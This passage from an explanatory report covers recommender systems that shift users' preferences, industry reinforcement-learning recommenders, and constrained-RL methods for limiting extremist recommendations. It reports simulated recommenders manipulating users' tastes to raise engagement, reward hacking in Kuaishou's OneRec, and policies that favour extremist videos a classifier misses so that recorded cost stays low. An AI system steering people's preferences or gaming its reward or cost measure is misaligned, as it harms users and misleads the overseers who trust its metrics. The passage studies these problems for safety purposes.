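where $x_t$ describes the item the user chose at step $t$, $u_t^{\pi}$ is the user's preferences under the new policy $\pi$, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what they would have been under the safe shift. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the item's value to a person with those preferences. Suppose that after a month on the new feed someone values a conspiracy video at 8, but after a month of random videos would have valued it at 3. That video adds 5 to the distance. If the person would have valued it at 8 anyway, it adds nothing.

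Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. These users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also choose more predictably, which allows a recommender to get more engagement from them. The researchers trained systems that planned one step ahead and systems that planned further, with and without a penalty for leaving the trust region. The table shows the value of the users' choices by three standards.

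| System | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term system got 31% more engagement than the one-step system. It did so by driving users into a narrow range of tastes far from their original ones, and their eventual choices had slightly negative value by their original standards. The one-step system pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly. One-step training therefore removes the direct reward for changing users' tastes but does not guarantee that those tastes stay the same.

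The penalty worked but reduced engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, although the long-term system lost 30% of its engagement and ended up below the unpenalised one-step system. Simulated engagement does not translate into revenue. Still, engineers at Kuaishou count a 0.1% gain in time spent on the app as statistically significant (*OneRec Technical Report*, 2025), and a company that works for gains this small would not readily accept a loss of several per cent.

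Those figures come from tests in which the researchers had full access to the simulated users, whereas a company would have only the learned model. When Carroll and colleagues relied on that model, it correctly ranked both penalised long-term systems above both unpenalised ones, but it scored the worst system too highly, giving it a total of 7.17 across the three standards when the true figure was 3.36. An error of this size may not matter to a company choosing between two recommenders, but it could let a harmful system pass if the company had to keep preference shifts below a fixed limit.

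Random recommendations are also an odd standard for how preferences develop naturally. On a platform that hosts extremist videos, a random feed would include some of them. The trust region also penalises good changes, such as a new interest in science that random videos would never have sparked, and Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies the same idea by capping how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in a single step. These caps still require a baseline, and the right one depends on a person's culture and stage of life.

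Like Kasirzadeh and Evans, Carroll and colleagues designed a setting in which manipulation is rewarded. They note that not every real setting rewards it, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. The bot experiments on YouTube are evidence against steering, since the recommender offered far-right viewers milder videos than they went on to watch. But the bots spent only a few days on the site, and their preferences could not change.

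### What companies use

A recommender needs a long horizon to gain directly from steering its users, and most companies still train theirs on immediate feedback. YouTube was an early exception. Chen and colleagues presented its REINFORCE recommender in 2019, and YouTube's engineers reported a successor in 2022 that also learned to estimate long-run reward. Another YouTube experiment from 2019 maximised total viewing time in a session, which ended when the viewer closed the app or returned to the home screen. Training over a session can reward the system for recommending a video that leads to another, but not for changing someone's views over several months.

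The podcast recommender that Maystre and colleagues built for the streaming service Spotify predicts much further ahead, estimating how much a recommendation will add to a listener's use of the app over about 60 days. It serves hundreds of millions of people. In one test, it increased the listening time that came from recommendations by 81% among affected users. Its designers attribute the increase to habits, because the podcasts people are most likely to try once are often not the ones they keep returning to.

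Spotify therefore trains a recommender to change what people do, but it credits each recommendation only with future listening to the same podcast. A strategy of showing users one source to raise their clicks on another, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, would receive no reward. An extremist podcast with very loyal listeners would still score well.

Spotify's engineers chose this design because they could not measure broader effects. They compare this to estimating how a single unhealthy meal affects someone's health over a lifetime. Their offline experiments suggest that a general-purpose method could need up to 120,000 times as much data. This is somewhat reassuring about accidental steering, because if engineers who are looking for the long-run effect of one recommendation struggle to detect it, a learning algorithm will struggle too. Effects that are large or that appear within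 a session are easier to detect.

Kuaishou's OneRec, which generates recommendations with a single model, uses reinforcement learning. In 2025 it handled about a quarter of requests on Kuaishou's main apps, which had 400 million daily users. The model generates 512 video recommendations for each of a random 1% of the users in its training data. A separate *reward model* then scores each video by combining predicted responses such as likes, comments and watch time. Engineers also adjust the scores to limit low-quality viral videos. Training makes high-scoring videos more likely to be recommended. Each video is scored separately, so training doesn't reward a recommendation for what the user does the following week.

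OneRec ran into a different problem, *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. In one series of tests, Kuaishou's engineers used the predicted chance that a user would watch a video as the reward. When they switched to training on candidates from the latest version of the model, the average prediction rose by 5.6%, but time spent on the app rose by only 0.04%. The *OneRec Technical Report* attributes the gap to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking".

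The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) lists reward hacking as a weakness of relying only on a reward model, and describes a reward based on user behavior. The system compares the time a user spent on a video with the time they spent on earlier videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter count as successes, and a video the user marks as disliked counts as a failure. Kuaishou's engineers write that this avoids reward hacking.

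Using users' own feedback as the reward removes the chance to exploit a reward model's mistakes. It does not address tampering, because the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation also earned its reward from users' own clicks. OneRec-V2 has less incentive to steer people mainly because each reward still covers a single video. That may change, because its engineers say they want later versions to optimise long-term value directly.

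Reinforcement learning has spread since then, mostly in this short-term form. *GenRec* (2026) describes a generative recommender that the Chinese retailer JD trained with reinforcement learning and now uses for its whole homepage feed. On Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, a generative model supplies 57% of the videos people see, according to *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), although separate ranking stages still decide their order. Pinterest has tested a longer-term approach. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system that also rewards what users do after the first response, which Pinterest tested on 1.5% of its home feed traffic for three to four weeks.

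Reward models remain a weak point. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning did not significantly increase engagement in a live test, and concludes that higher reward-model scores do not necessarily mean more engagement. In *Exploration of Reinforcement Learning in Generative Recommendation Models*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that several standard algorithms became unstable when applied to recommendation. Their method was steadier, but they warn that it would inherit any blind spots in the reward model. They tested it only on existing datasets, so they could not observe its effects on users.

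### Feedback loops without planning

A recommender can change its audience over time even if it doesn't plan ahead, because companies keep retraining it on how people react, and those reactions depend on what earlier versions showed them.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a small simulation by Chen and colleagues that illustrates part of this. Ten items were worth from 1 to 10 points, and an old policy had shown the least valuable ones most often. A new policy trained on the old one's records favoured the middle items and missed the best one, because it had learned to show each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy had shown it.

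Small differences in click rates compound if a company repeatedly retrains its recommender on clicks. Suppose someone clicks on 12% of angry political videos and 10% of cooking videos, and the first policy shows equal numbers of each. If each new policy shows videos in proportion to the clicks they got in the previous round, after ten rounds the ratio of angry to cooking videos would be $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2 to 1. Angry videos would then make up 86% of the feed, even though the person's tastes had not changed. If seeing more angry videos also makes someone more likely to click on them, the feed will tilt faster. YouTube's reweighting of its logs corrects for which videos the old policy showed, but it cannot undo a change in the viewer's tastes.

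Frequent retraining is now normal. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a system that suggests searches on the shopping site Taobao and learns from users' clicks every day. In a ten-day test, the daily updates raised the share of suggestions that people clicked. OneRec-V2, Kuaishou's video recommender, trains partly on users' responses to its own recommendations, and the company's engineers found that this improved most measures of engagement. When they let the system answer every request from a test group, likes, comments and shares rose, but views of new videos fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on its lighter version. The engineers do not attribute the fall to a feedback loop, but it shows that a system can raise engagement while narrowing what people watch.

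The way companies choose between systems can also favour steering. Kuaishou tests new versions on a fraction of users for a week and checks whether those users stay longer and come back more often. If one version makes people more dependent on the app, or angrier, and they return more often as a result, it will win the test, even if its model only predicts the next click. Over many tests, the company selects for long-term effects that no model was trained to produce.

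Users can resist some of this steering. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who know that a feed influences them and cut back on what they consume. In this model, cutting back can prevent or limit unwanted shifts in opinion while leaving people some enjoyment of the platform. But users have to notice the influence, and gradual changes are easy to miss.

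The experiment on X is the closest thing to evidence of such a loop in real people. X's algorithmic feed led some users to follow conservative activists, and the recommender also uses those follows to choose what to show next. Nothing in the experiment suggests that X's system planned this, and such a loop can form without planning.

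## Writing "do not recommend extremist content" as a constraint

To write a rule against extremist recommendations into a recommender's training, a designer has to choose a cost to record, a way of adding it up across videos and users, and a limit on the total. How the cost is added up determines which users the rule protects.

### The constrained problem

Researchers who work on safe reinforcement learning often state such rules as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). It keeps the states, actions, transition function and rewards of an ordinary Markov decision process and adds one or more costs, each with a limit. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the general form. For the video app, a simple version covers one week in which a user gets $T = 100$ recommendations. As before, the state $s_t$ is the app's record of the user, the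 action $a_t$ is the next video, the reward $r_t$ is the minutes watched, and $\pi$ is the policy for picking videos. The constraint adds two quantities:

- $c_t$, the cost, is 1 if the video is extremist and 0 otherwise.
- $d$, the limit, is the highest average weekly cost the company will accept.

Two totals describe how a policy performs:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t\right], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right],$$

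and the problem is

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average result of using policy $\pi$, taken over users, the videos the policy picks for them, and their responses. The limit therefore applies to the user population and not to any one person.

The formula also does not penalize any cost below the limit. If two policies are both within the limit, training favors the one with slightly more viewing time, even if it shows twice as many extremist videos.

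Many versions of the CMDP discount later costs in the same way as later rewards, which would be a poor choice here. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an extremist video 20 places further down the session counts 0.12 times as much as one at the start, so a policy could reduce its cost by showing such videos later. A plain count, which Ray and colleagues used in their robot experiments, avoids this.

The general form allows several costs. A company could set separate limits for extremist videos and videos that encourage self-harm, so that recommending fewer of one would not allow it to recommend more of the other. Ray and colleagues combined all their robots' unsafe contacts into a single cost, so a robot could make more of one kind of contact if it made fewer of another.

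Mathematically, a constraint does not have to be about safety. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023), researchers at the video company Kuaishou use constrained reinforcement learning to balance one kind of engagement against others on their app. Their main goal is watch time, and their constraints concern likes, follows and shares.

### Two policies with the same average

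If the app has a million users and the company sets $d = 0.1$, the constraint allows up to 100,000 extremist recommendations a week, out of 100 million in total.

Policy A scatters the extremist items at random, so the number each user sees follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare and independent events, with a mean of 0.1. About 905,000 users see no extremist items, 90,500 see one, and 4,700 see two or more. Policy B shows 20 extremist items to each of 5,000 users and none to anyone else.

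Both policies meet the limit exactly, but they treat the most exposed users very differently. The worst-off 1% is 10,000 people. Under policy A, this group consists of the 4,679 people who saw at least two items, 9,516 items between them, and 5,321 people who saw one. Their average is

$$\frac{9{,}516 + 5{,}321}{10{,}000} \approx 1.5.$$

Under policy B, the group contains all 5,000 exposed users and 5,000 who saw nothing, so the average is $100{,}000 / 10{,}000 = 10$.

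An average limit does put some bound on concentration. If the mean is 0.1, at most 0.5% of users can see 20 or more items, because 0.5% of users seeing 20 items each already brings the mean to 0.1. Policy B reaches this bound, so it is the worst case the limit permits for a threshold of 20 items.

Training would also tend to find a policy like B. Suppose 20,000 of the million users are fans, who watch six minutes longer for every extremist item they get, up to 20 items a week. Everyone else watches one minute less per item. Compared with showing no extremist items, policy A loses 86,000 minutes a week, because 98% of its items go to people who dislike them. If policy B picks its 5,000 users from among the fans, it gains 600,000 minutes. An average limit restricts how many extremist items are recommended, but not who gets them. Maximizing the reward therefore directs them to the people most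 drawn to them, who on YouTube in 2020 were a very small group.

### Limits that protect individual users

A designer can keep the same cost and add it up differently. Let $N$ be the number of extremist items one user gets in a week. The average limit is then $\mathbb{E}[N] \le 0.1$. Ray and colleagues mention three alternatives.

One is to set a limit in every state:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[c(s,a)\right] \le 0.001 \quad \text{for every } s.$$

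The chance that the next recommendation is extremist is then at most one in a thousand, whatever the person has watched so far. Over 100 recommendations, the expected number of extremist ones is at most 0.1 for every person, including the fans. Policy A meets this limit, but Policy B breaks it because the chance averages 20% for 5,000 people.

This is the only one of the four limits that covers each user regardless of who they are, and it is also the least flexible. Many rankers always pick the highest-scoring video, so in any given state their chance of showing an extremist item next is either 0 or 1, and every limit below 1 amounts to a ban. Gu and colleagues warn that a limit of zero can hurt performance on the main task. A video app with perfect labels would lose little, since extremist videos are a tiny part of its catalogue, but with imperfect labels it would also lose every harmless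 video that its classifier flags by mistake.

A *chance constraint* limits how many people exceed some threshold:

$$P(N \ge 3) \le 0.01.$$

This constraint allows at most 1% of users to get three or more extremist items in a week. Policy A gives about 155 users that many and policy B gives 5,000, or 0.5%, so both pass. A user who gets 20 items counts the same as one who gets three, so showing more extremist items to someone who has already had three doesn't affect whether a policy passes.

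A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) closes this gap by using the average among the worst-off share of users, which is the figure of 1.5 or 10 worked out above. In general, for the worst-off share $\alpha$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(N) = \min_{\nu} \left\{ \nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(N - \nu, 0)\right] \right\}.$$

The best value of $\nu$ is the number of items at the edge of the worst-off group. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the best value under policy A is 1. People exceed one item by an average of 0.0048, so the formula gives $1 + 0.0048/0.01 \approx 1.5$. Under policy B, the best value is 0 and the formula gives $0.1/0.01 = 10$. A CVaR limit of 2 would therefore allow policy A and forbid policy B.

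The table compares the four limits when each is used alone. Its last column describes what a policy that maximised viewing time would do, given the 20,000 fans.

| Limit | Policy A | Policy B | Policy with the most viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at most 0.1 | Allowed | Allowed | 100,000 items, all to fans |
| Chance of at most 0.001 in every state | Allowed | Forbidden | 2,000 items, an average of 0.1 per fan |
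| At most 1% of users get three or more | Allowed | Allowed | 220,000 items: 20 each to half the fans, two each to the rest |
| Average of at most 2 among the worst-off 1% | Allowed | Forbidden | 40,000 items, two per fan |

The chance constraint is the weakest of the four in this example, although it sounds stricter than a limit on the average. The CVaR limit still lets the app serve the fans' taste, but reduces the gain in viewing time from 600,000 minutes to 240,000. A company that also worried about total exposure could impose both the average and CVaR limits.

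### Which users are worst off

Whether policy A is better depends partly on how the videos cause harm. Policy A exposes about 95,000 people to extremist material every week, 19 times as many as policy B, so it is worse if a single video can do serious harm, for example by showing a killing. Policy B is much worse if the danger is that people gradually absorb an ideology from repeated exposure. Anyone who chooses a CVaR limit over an average one is therefore assuming that harm grows faster than the number of videos a person watches, or that it is unfair to concentrate harm on a few people.

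A designer who assumes that harm grows with repetition can also build this into the cost function. Suppose the first extremist item in a week costs 1, the second 3, the third 5, and so on, so that $N$ items cost $N^2$. The average cost is then 0.11 under policy A and 2 under policy B, so an ordinary limit on the average can allow A and rule out B. The app's record of the user would have to include a running count of the extremist items shown that week. Ray and colleagues point out that designers can express a very wide range of requirements through the choice of cost function.

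The length of the period matters too. If policy B picks the same 5,000 users every week, each gets 1,040 extremist items a year. If it picks a new group every week, 260,000 users get 20 each over the year. The weekly CVaR is 10 in both cases. Policy A, which looks mild over one week, would show at least one extremist item to more than 99% of users over a year.

All these versions count an item the same way for every user. *SafeScreen* (2026), which describes a video system for vulnerable users, argues that this misses much of the risk. Its examples are children, trauma survivors and people with dementia, and it notes that a video that calms one person may disturb another with the same diagnosis. The cost $c(s,a)$ can account for these differences because it may depend on the user's state as well as the video. A platform would then need to collect or guess sensitive information about who is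 vulnerable.

CVaR needs no such information about the user. *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation* (Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues) used it to improve recommendations for people whom standard training serves badly. At each training step, the method finds the share of a batch of examples with the largest errors and updates the model to reduce those errors. Other methods they tested required assigning every user to a group in advance. On data from an online shop, CVaR raised a standard accuracy score from 0.214 to 0.225 for people with niche tastes and from 0.225 to 0.239 overall.

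So focusing on the worst-off users does not always make the average worse. But in that experiment, the worst-off users were those for whom the model failed to predict what they would look at next, and better predictions are good for engagement. *Safe Collaborative Filtering* (2023) also uses CVaR to help dissatisfied users, partly because a business loses customers if it neglects them. The users most exposed to extremist content may be among the platform's most satisfied, in which case the company has no commercial reason to protect them from it.

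### A recommender designed for worst-case users

The closest precedent for a CVaR limit on harmful recommendations is *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone*, a 2020 workshop paper by Singh and colleagues at Google. *Alex Beutel's Research* lists the paper among Beutel's publications and Singh as an intern that year. Beutel had also worked on the REINFORCE recommender for YouTube.

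Gu and colleagues report that Singh and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning and used CVaR to constrain the "health risk" that builds up over a user's sequence of recommendations. In the million-user example, this approach would focus on the people who get 20 items rather than on the average of 0.1, and would train the policy to reduce their exposure first.

Other papers describe the method differently. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) describes it as balancing health risk against an engagement-based reward, which sounds more like a penalty than a fixed limit. Acharya and colleagues say the method applies CVaR to the worst-case *reward* trajectories.

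These differences matter to anyone who wants to reuse the idea. If the reward is engagement alone, the worst cases are users who watch very little. The 5,000 users of policy B watch more than they otherwise would, so a system that improved the worst rewards might ignore them. CVaR protects them only if it applies to the harm, or to a reward that already includes the harm. Ray and colleagues similarly object that risk measures on a single reward mix up task performance with safety.

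Researchers have continued to use recommenders as an example of why constraints matter. *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints* (Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues, 2024) cites Singh and colleagues for the requirement that users not see offending content. Gu and colleagues give the example of false or racially discriminatory information, and Wei's *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI* lists recommenders alongside self-driving cars and healthcare. All three mention recommenders only briefly in work on general methods, and none adds evidence about what a constraint would do on a real platform.

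### Why not a penalty

A simpler approach is to subtract the cost from the reward and train on

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda J_c(\pi),$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed price for each extremist recommendation, here in minutes of viewing. Ray and colleagues' objection that the designer has to guess this price matters because a system may learn unsafe behaviour if the price is too low, and may not learn the task at all if it is too high.

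A guessed penalty can miss the target badly, as the fans show. Each extremist item shown to a fan adds six minutes of engagement. If the penalty is five minutes per item, the policy shows all 20,000 fans as many as they will watch, which is 400,000 items and an average of 0.4 per user. If the penalty is seven, it shows none. The company wanted an average of at most 0.1, but the designer could not work out from that limit alone that the penalty should be six. Real users vary more than this, so exposure would fall gradually as the penalty rose, but the designer would still need to know how much engagement each user's extremist viewing adds.

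A penalty that works can stop working when the engagement formula changes. If engineers double the points for watch time, each item shown to a fan earns the equivalent of 12 minutes, and a penalty of seven no longer keeps the system from showing it. Someone tuning the formula could make this change without thinking about extremist content. The change does not affect the meaning of a limit of 0.1. Algorithms for constrained problems often use a penalty internally, but they adjust it during training according to whether the policy exceeds the limit.

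A company could find a suitable penalty by trying several values, but on a live platform, each trial with too low a penalty exposes people to extremist material. Ray and colleagues also argue that a fixed penalty concerns only the policy at the end of training and does nothing to keep the system safe while it learns.

They propose measuring safety during learning by the *cost rate*, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of actions. For the video app, the limit of 0.1 per 100 recommendations corresponds to a cost rate of 0.001. Suppose a new recommender shows each user an average of one extremist item in its first week and 0.05 in each week after that. The average over ten weeks is 0.145 per week, so training breaks the limit even though the final policy is well within it.

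Over a full year the average falls to 0.068, and the same run passes. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a long run can average away early harm in this way. Stradi and colleagues use a stricter measure that adds up only the excess in each period:

$$V = \sum_k \max\left(0, \; J_c(\pi_k) - d\right),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the policy in week $k$. The first week contributes 0.9, and no number of good weeks reduces it. They give the example of a self-driving car, where avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. For extremist content this seems the better measure, since the people who saw a million extremist items in the first week gain nothing from other people's safer feeds in December.

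Stating a constraint does not by itself make training safe. Ray and colleagues concede that the CMDP framework defines which policies are acceptable but provides no method for keeping to them during learning. Stradi and colleagues describe a 2009 proof by Mannor and colleagues that, when an adversary chooses the rewards and costs, no algorithm can guarantee that both its lost reward and its violations become negligible per round. Lost reward here is measured against the best policy that meets the constraints on average. Extremists who disguise their uploads to get past moderators somewhat resemble such an adversary. However, Stradi and colleagues show that the guarantees weaken gradually as conditions change more, so a constraint is still useful when change is slow.

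Finally, Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost does not make the system meaningfully safer. For example, a robot that stays a metre away from people may be no safer at two metres. A constraint's limit can naturally be set at this point, whereas under a penalty the system keeps lowering the cost and loses performance for no benefit.

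This argument fits extremist content poorly. If the app cut its extremist recommendations from 100,000 a week to 50,000, there would be 50,000 fewer occasions for harm, and there is no obvious reason that preventing these would matter less than preventing earlier ones. A limit above zero is more likely to reflect labelling errors, or a compromise with engagement or free expression, than a level at which exposure becomes harmless. If so, it is a drawback that training does not penalize exposure below the limit. A designer could keep the constraint to prevent the worst outcomes and add a small penalty to discourage exposure below the limit.

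The strongest argument for constraints is therefore that a limit is easier to explain and debate than a penalty. A company can explain a limit of 0.1 extremist items per user to a regulator or its own staff, and they can argue about whether it is too high. Few people outside the engineering team could judge whether the penalty for an extremist recommendation should equal six minutes of viewing or seven.

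### Someone still has to define the cost

One objection is that a constraint only moves the specification problem. Reward functions fail when designers leave things out or accidentally reward the wrong behaviour, and a cost function written by the same designers can fail in the same ways.

Chee and colleagues give an example in which a reasonable-looking formula has no effect. They model a platform that never recommends harmful items, although users who reject its recommendations may find such items elsewhere. Let $p$ be the probability that a user clicks on a recommendation, and $h$ the share of harmful choices among those that users make on their own. If the platform maximises clicks minus a penalty for harm, its objective is

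$$p - \lambda(1-p)h = (1 + \lambda h)\,p - \lambda h.$$

When users' tastes are fixed, $h$ is a constant, and the objective rises with $p$ whatever the penalty. The platform would therefore maximise clicks, just as it would without any concern for harm. Replacing the penalty with a constraint would not help, because requiring $(1-p)h \le d$ is the same as requiring $p \ge 1 - d/h$, which again only pushes the platform towards more clicks. The problem is the model of harm, which leaves out the possibility that recommendations change what people look for.

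Ray and colleagues reply that constraints also work with the main alternative to writing such formulas by hand, which is learning them from human judgements. A system that can learn a reward function from people's ratings can learn a cost function in the same way. They also conjecture that separating instructions into "do"s and "don't"s makes the "don't"s easier to learn and more reliable. Designers could reuse a rule against hitting people whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product would be little help in teaching it to assemble another.

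The first part of this reply is sound, and YouTube already does something similar when it trains a classifier on evaluators' ratings of borderline videos. But the argument shows only that constraints don't make the specification problem harder, while the conjecture is that they make it easier. Ray and colleagues' experiments could not test the conjecture because their simulator reports every unsafe contact exactly, so the robots never had to learn from an incorrect cost.

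The comparison with hitting people also only partly applies to extremist content. A company could use the same cost function for its home page, search results and short-video feed, and would not have to rebuild it when it changed how it rewards engagement. This is an advantage over combining the cost and the reward in one function. But people agree far more about what counts as hitting someone than about what counts as extremism, and a definition suited to one country may be wrong in another.

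Training can also magnify the effect of any mistake in the definition. Suppose the app's classifier misses a fifth of extremist videos. If the app recommended extremist videos without regard to their labels, actual exposure would be 25% higher than the recorded figure. But training a policy to maximise viewing time under a limit favours the videos the classifier misses, because fans watch them and they don't count towards the limit. If there were enough of these videos, the policy could give all 20,000 fans 20 of them a week. Recorded exposure would then be zero, while actual exposure would average 0.4 items per user, four times the limit.

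## Training a policy to stay within the limit

Once a company has chosen a cost and a limit, its engineers need an algorithm that finds a good policy within the limit. The most common choice is the *Lagrangian method*, which subtracts a penalty from the reward for each extremist recommendation. The algorithm adjusts the size of the penalty during training, so engineers don't have to guess it in advance.

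### Learning the price

The method combines the reward, the cost and the limit in one formula:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right).$$

The number $\lambda$, called the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the price of one unit of cost. Training changes the policy to make $L$ larger and changes the price to make $L$ smaller. Each round has three steps:

1. The app makes recommendations with its current policy and records the average reward and cost.
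2. The algorithm changes the policy to increase the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost.
3. The algorithm raises the price if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below.

The rule for the third step is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number that sets how fast the price moves. The maximum stops the price from becoming negative, which would give the app a bonus for recommending extremist videos.

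Suppose an app has only two videos. A mainstream one earns 4 minutes of viewing and costs nothing. An extremist one earns 6 minutes and has a cost of 1. The limit is 0.001 per recommendation, which is the same as 0.1 per 100 recommendations. If the policy shows the extremist video with probability $p$, then $J_r = 4 + 2p$ and $J_c = p$, so

$$L = 4 + (2 - \lambda)\,p + 0.001\lambda.$$

When $\lambda$ is below 2, $L$ grows with $p$, so the best response is to show the extremist video every time. When $\lambda$ is above 2, the best response is never to show it. At exactly 2, every value of $p$ gives the same $L$.

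In practice the policy moves toward the best response in small steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the quantity that guides each step:

$$A(s,a) = A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a).$$

Here $A_r$ is how much more reward a video brings than the policy's average choice, and $A_c$ is how much more cost. If the policy currently shows the two videos equally often, its average reward is 5 minutes and its average cost is 0.5. The extremist video exceeds those averages by 1 minute and 0.5, so $A_r = 1$ and $A_c = 0.5$. With a Lagrange multiplier of 1, the video scores $1 - 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, and training makes the policy show it more often. If the multiplier is 3, the score falls to $1 - 3 \times 0.5 = -0.5$, and the policy learns to show it less.

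### A budget that gets spent

The best policy within the limit shows the extremist video 0.1% of the time and yields 4.002 minutes of viewing per recommendation. A policy that never showed it would also satisfy the constraint but would yield 4 minutes, about a tenth of a second less. Over 100 million recommendations a week, the best policy adds 200,000 minutes of viewing and recommends the extremist video 100,000 times.

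Under an average limit, training therefore produces a policy that recommends as much extremist content as the limit allows whenever extremist videos hold someone's attention longer than the alternatives. If the extremist video were watched for only 3 minutes, the policy would avoid it even with no penalty.

The final penalty for each extremist recommendation also shows how much the limit reduces viewing time. A penalty of 2 means that the company loses two minutes of viewing for each extremist recommendation the limit prevents. Cutting the limit from 0.001 to 0.0005 would lose 0.001 minutes per recommendation, or 100,000 minutes a week. Executives could weigh that loss against the harm that the lower limit would prevent.

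A company that doesn't want the policy to recommend as much extremist content as the limit allows can set the limit to zero. The penalty weight on extremist recommendations can then only rise, and in the two-video example it passes 2 and stays above it.

### Why training overshoots

When the Lagrange multiplier is 2, every mix of videos scores the same, so the right mix is no better for the policy than any other. At any other value, the policy's best response is to show the extremist video to everyone or to no one. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0, the step size $\eta$ is 0.1 and the policy always makes its best response. The app then shows everyone the extremist video for 21 rounds, while the multiplier rises by 0.0999 a round. Once the multiplier passes 2, the app stops showing the video. Exposure is now only 0.001 below the limit, so the multiplier falls by just 0.0001 a round and takes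 almost a thousand rounds to drop below 2. The app then shows everyone the extremist video for one round, the multiplier jumps back above 2, and the slow fall begins again.

In the long run, the app shows the extremist video in one round out of every thousand. Its average exposure is therefore 0.1%, as the company wanted, but the app achieves this by switching between two policies, one of which shows the video to every user.

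In real training, the policy changes gradually and users differ in how much longer they would watch, so exposure falls bit by bit as the penalty rises. Because the policy responds slowly, it can still be over the limit when the penalty is already high enough. The penalty then keeps rising, and the policy later overcorrects. A smaller $\eta$ makes the swings gentler but prolongs the first stretch of violations, from 21 rounds to 201 if $\eta$ is 0.01. Starting with a high penalty would avoid that stretch, but the company would lose some engagement while the penalty came down. In this example, that takes 10,000 rounds from a penalty of 3 with $\eta$ at 0.1.

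*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) borrows a remedy from control engineering. The standard update reacts to accumulated violations. The paper adds one term for the size of the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing. The rate-of-change term can raise the penalty while the cost is still under the limit but climbing.

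The Lagrange multiplier tends to jump in a similar way. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises $L$ is zero when the cost is under the limit and as high as the algorithm allows when it is over. This would happen even if the cost were measured perfectly. Their method replaces the jump with a smooth response that can begin before the cost reaches the limit.

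Engineers have not agreed on a solution. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats both the standard update and Stooke and colleagues' version as special cases of a more general controller.

Training is harder if the company wants the limit to hold in every state, because each state then needs its own penalty weight (Lagrange multiplier). A neural network can learn these weights, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this makes the oscillation worse. The network may penalise safe states that resemble dangerous ones, and it may lose penalties that are still needed. The first mistake could lead a recommender to treat someone who watches news reports about extremists like someone who watches the extremists themselves.

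### Tests on simulated robots

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), an algorithm from 2017, calculates a new penalty at each update to keep the predicted cost within the limit, rather than adjusting the penalty slowly over many updates. It searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward that meets the limit and stays close to the old policy, since the predictions are reliable only for small changes. If the current cost is 0.0008 and the limit is 0.001, CPO allows only changes predicted to add 0.0002 or less.

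Ray and colleagues compared CPO with the Lagrangian method in their 2019 benchmark, Safety Gym. In its 18 constrained environments, simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run. The table shows averages over all the environments, relative to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that received no information about which steps were unsafe.

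| Algorithm | Return (task reward) | Violation (cost above the limit) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |

The Lagrangian version of PPO removed 97% of the excess cost but lost three-quarters of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but left most of the excess cost, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in CPO's approximations. This result contradicted the original CPO paper, whose lead author, Achiam, also co-wrote the benchmark paper.

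A policy can have a low violation score even if it has failed to learn its task. On the benchmark's four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian came close to meeting the limit, but its average return was 0.0. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and ran each only three times per environment, so they warned against treating the scores as the best each method could do.

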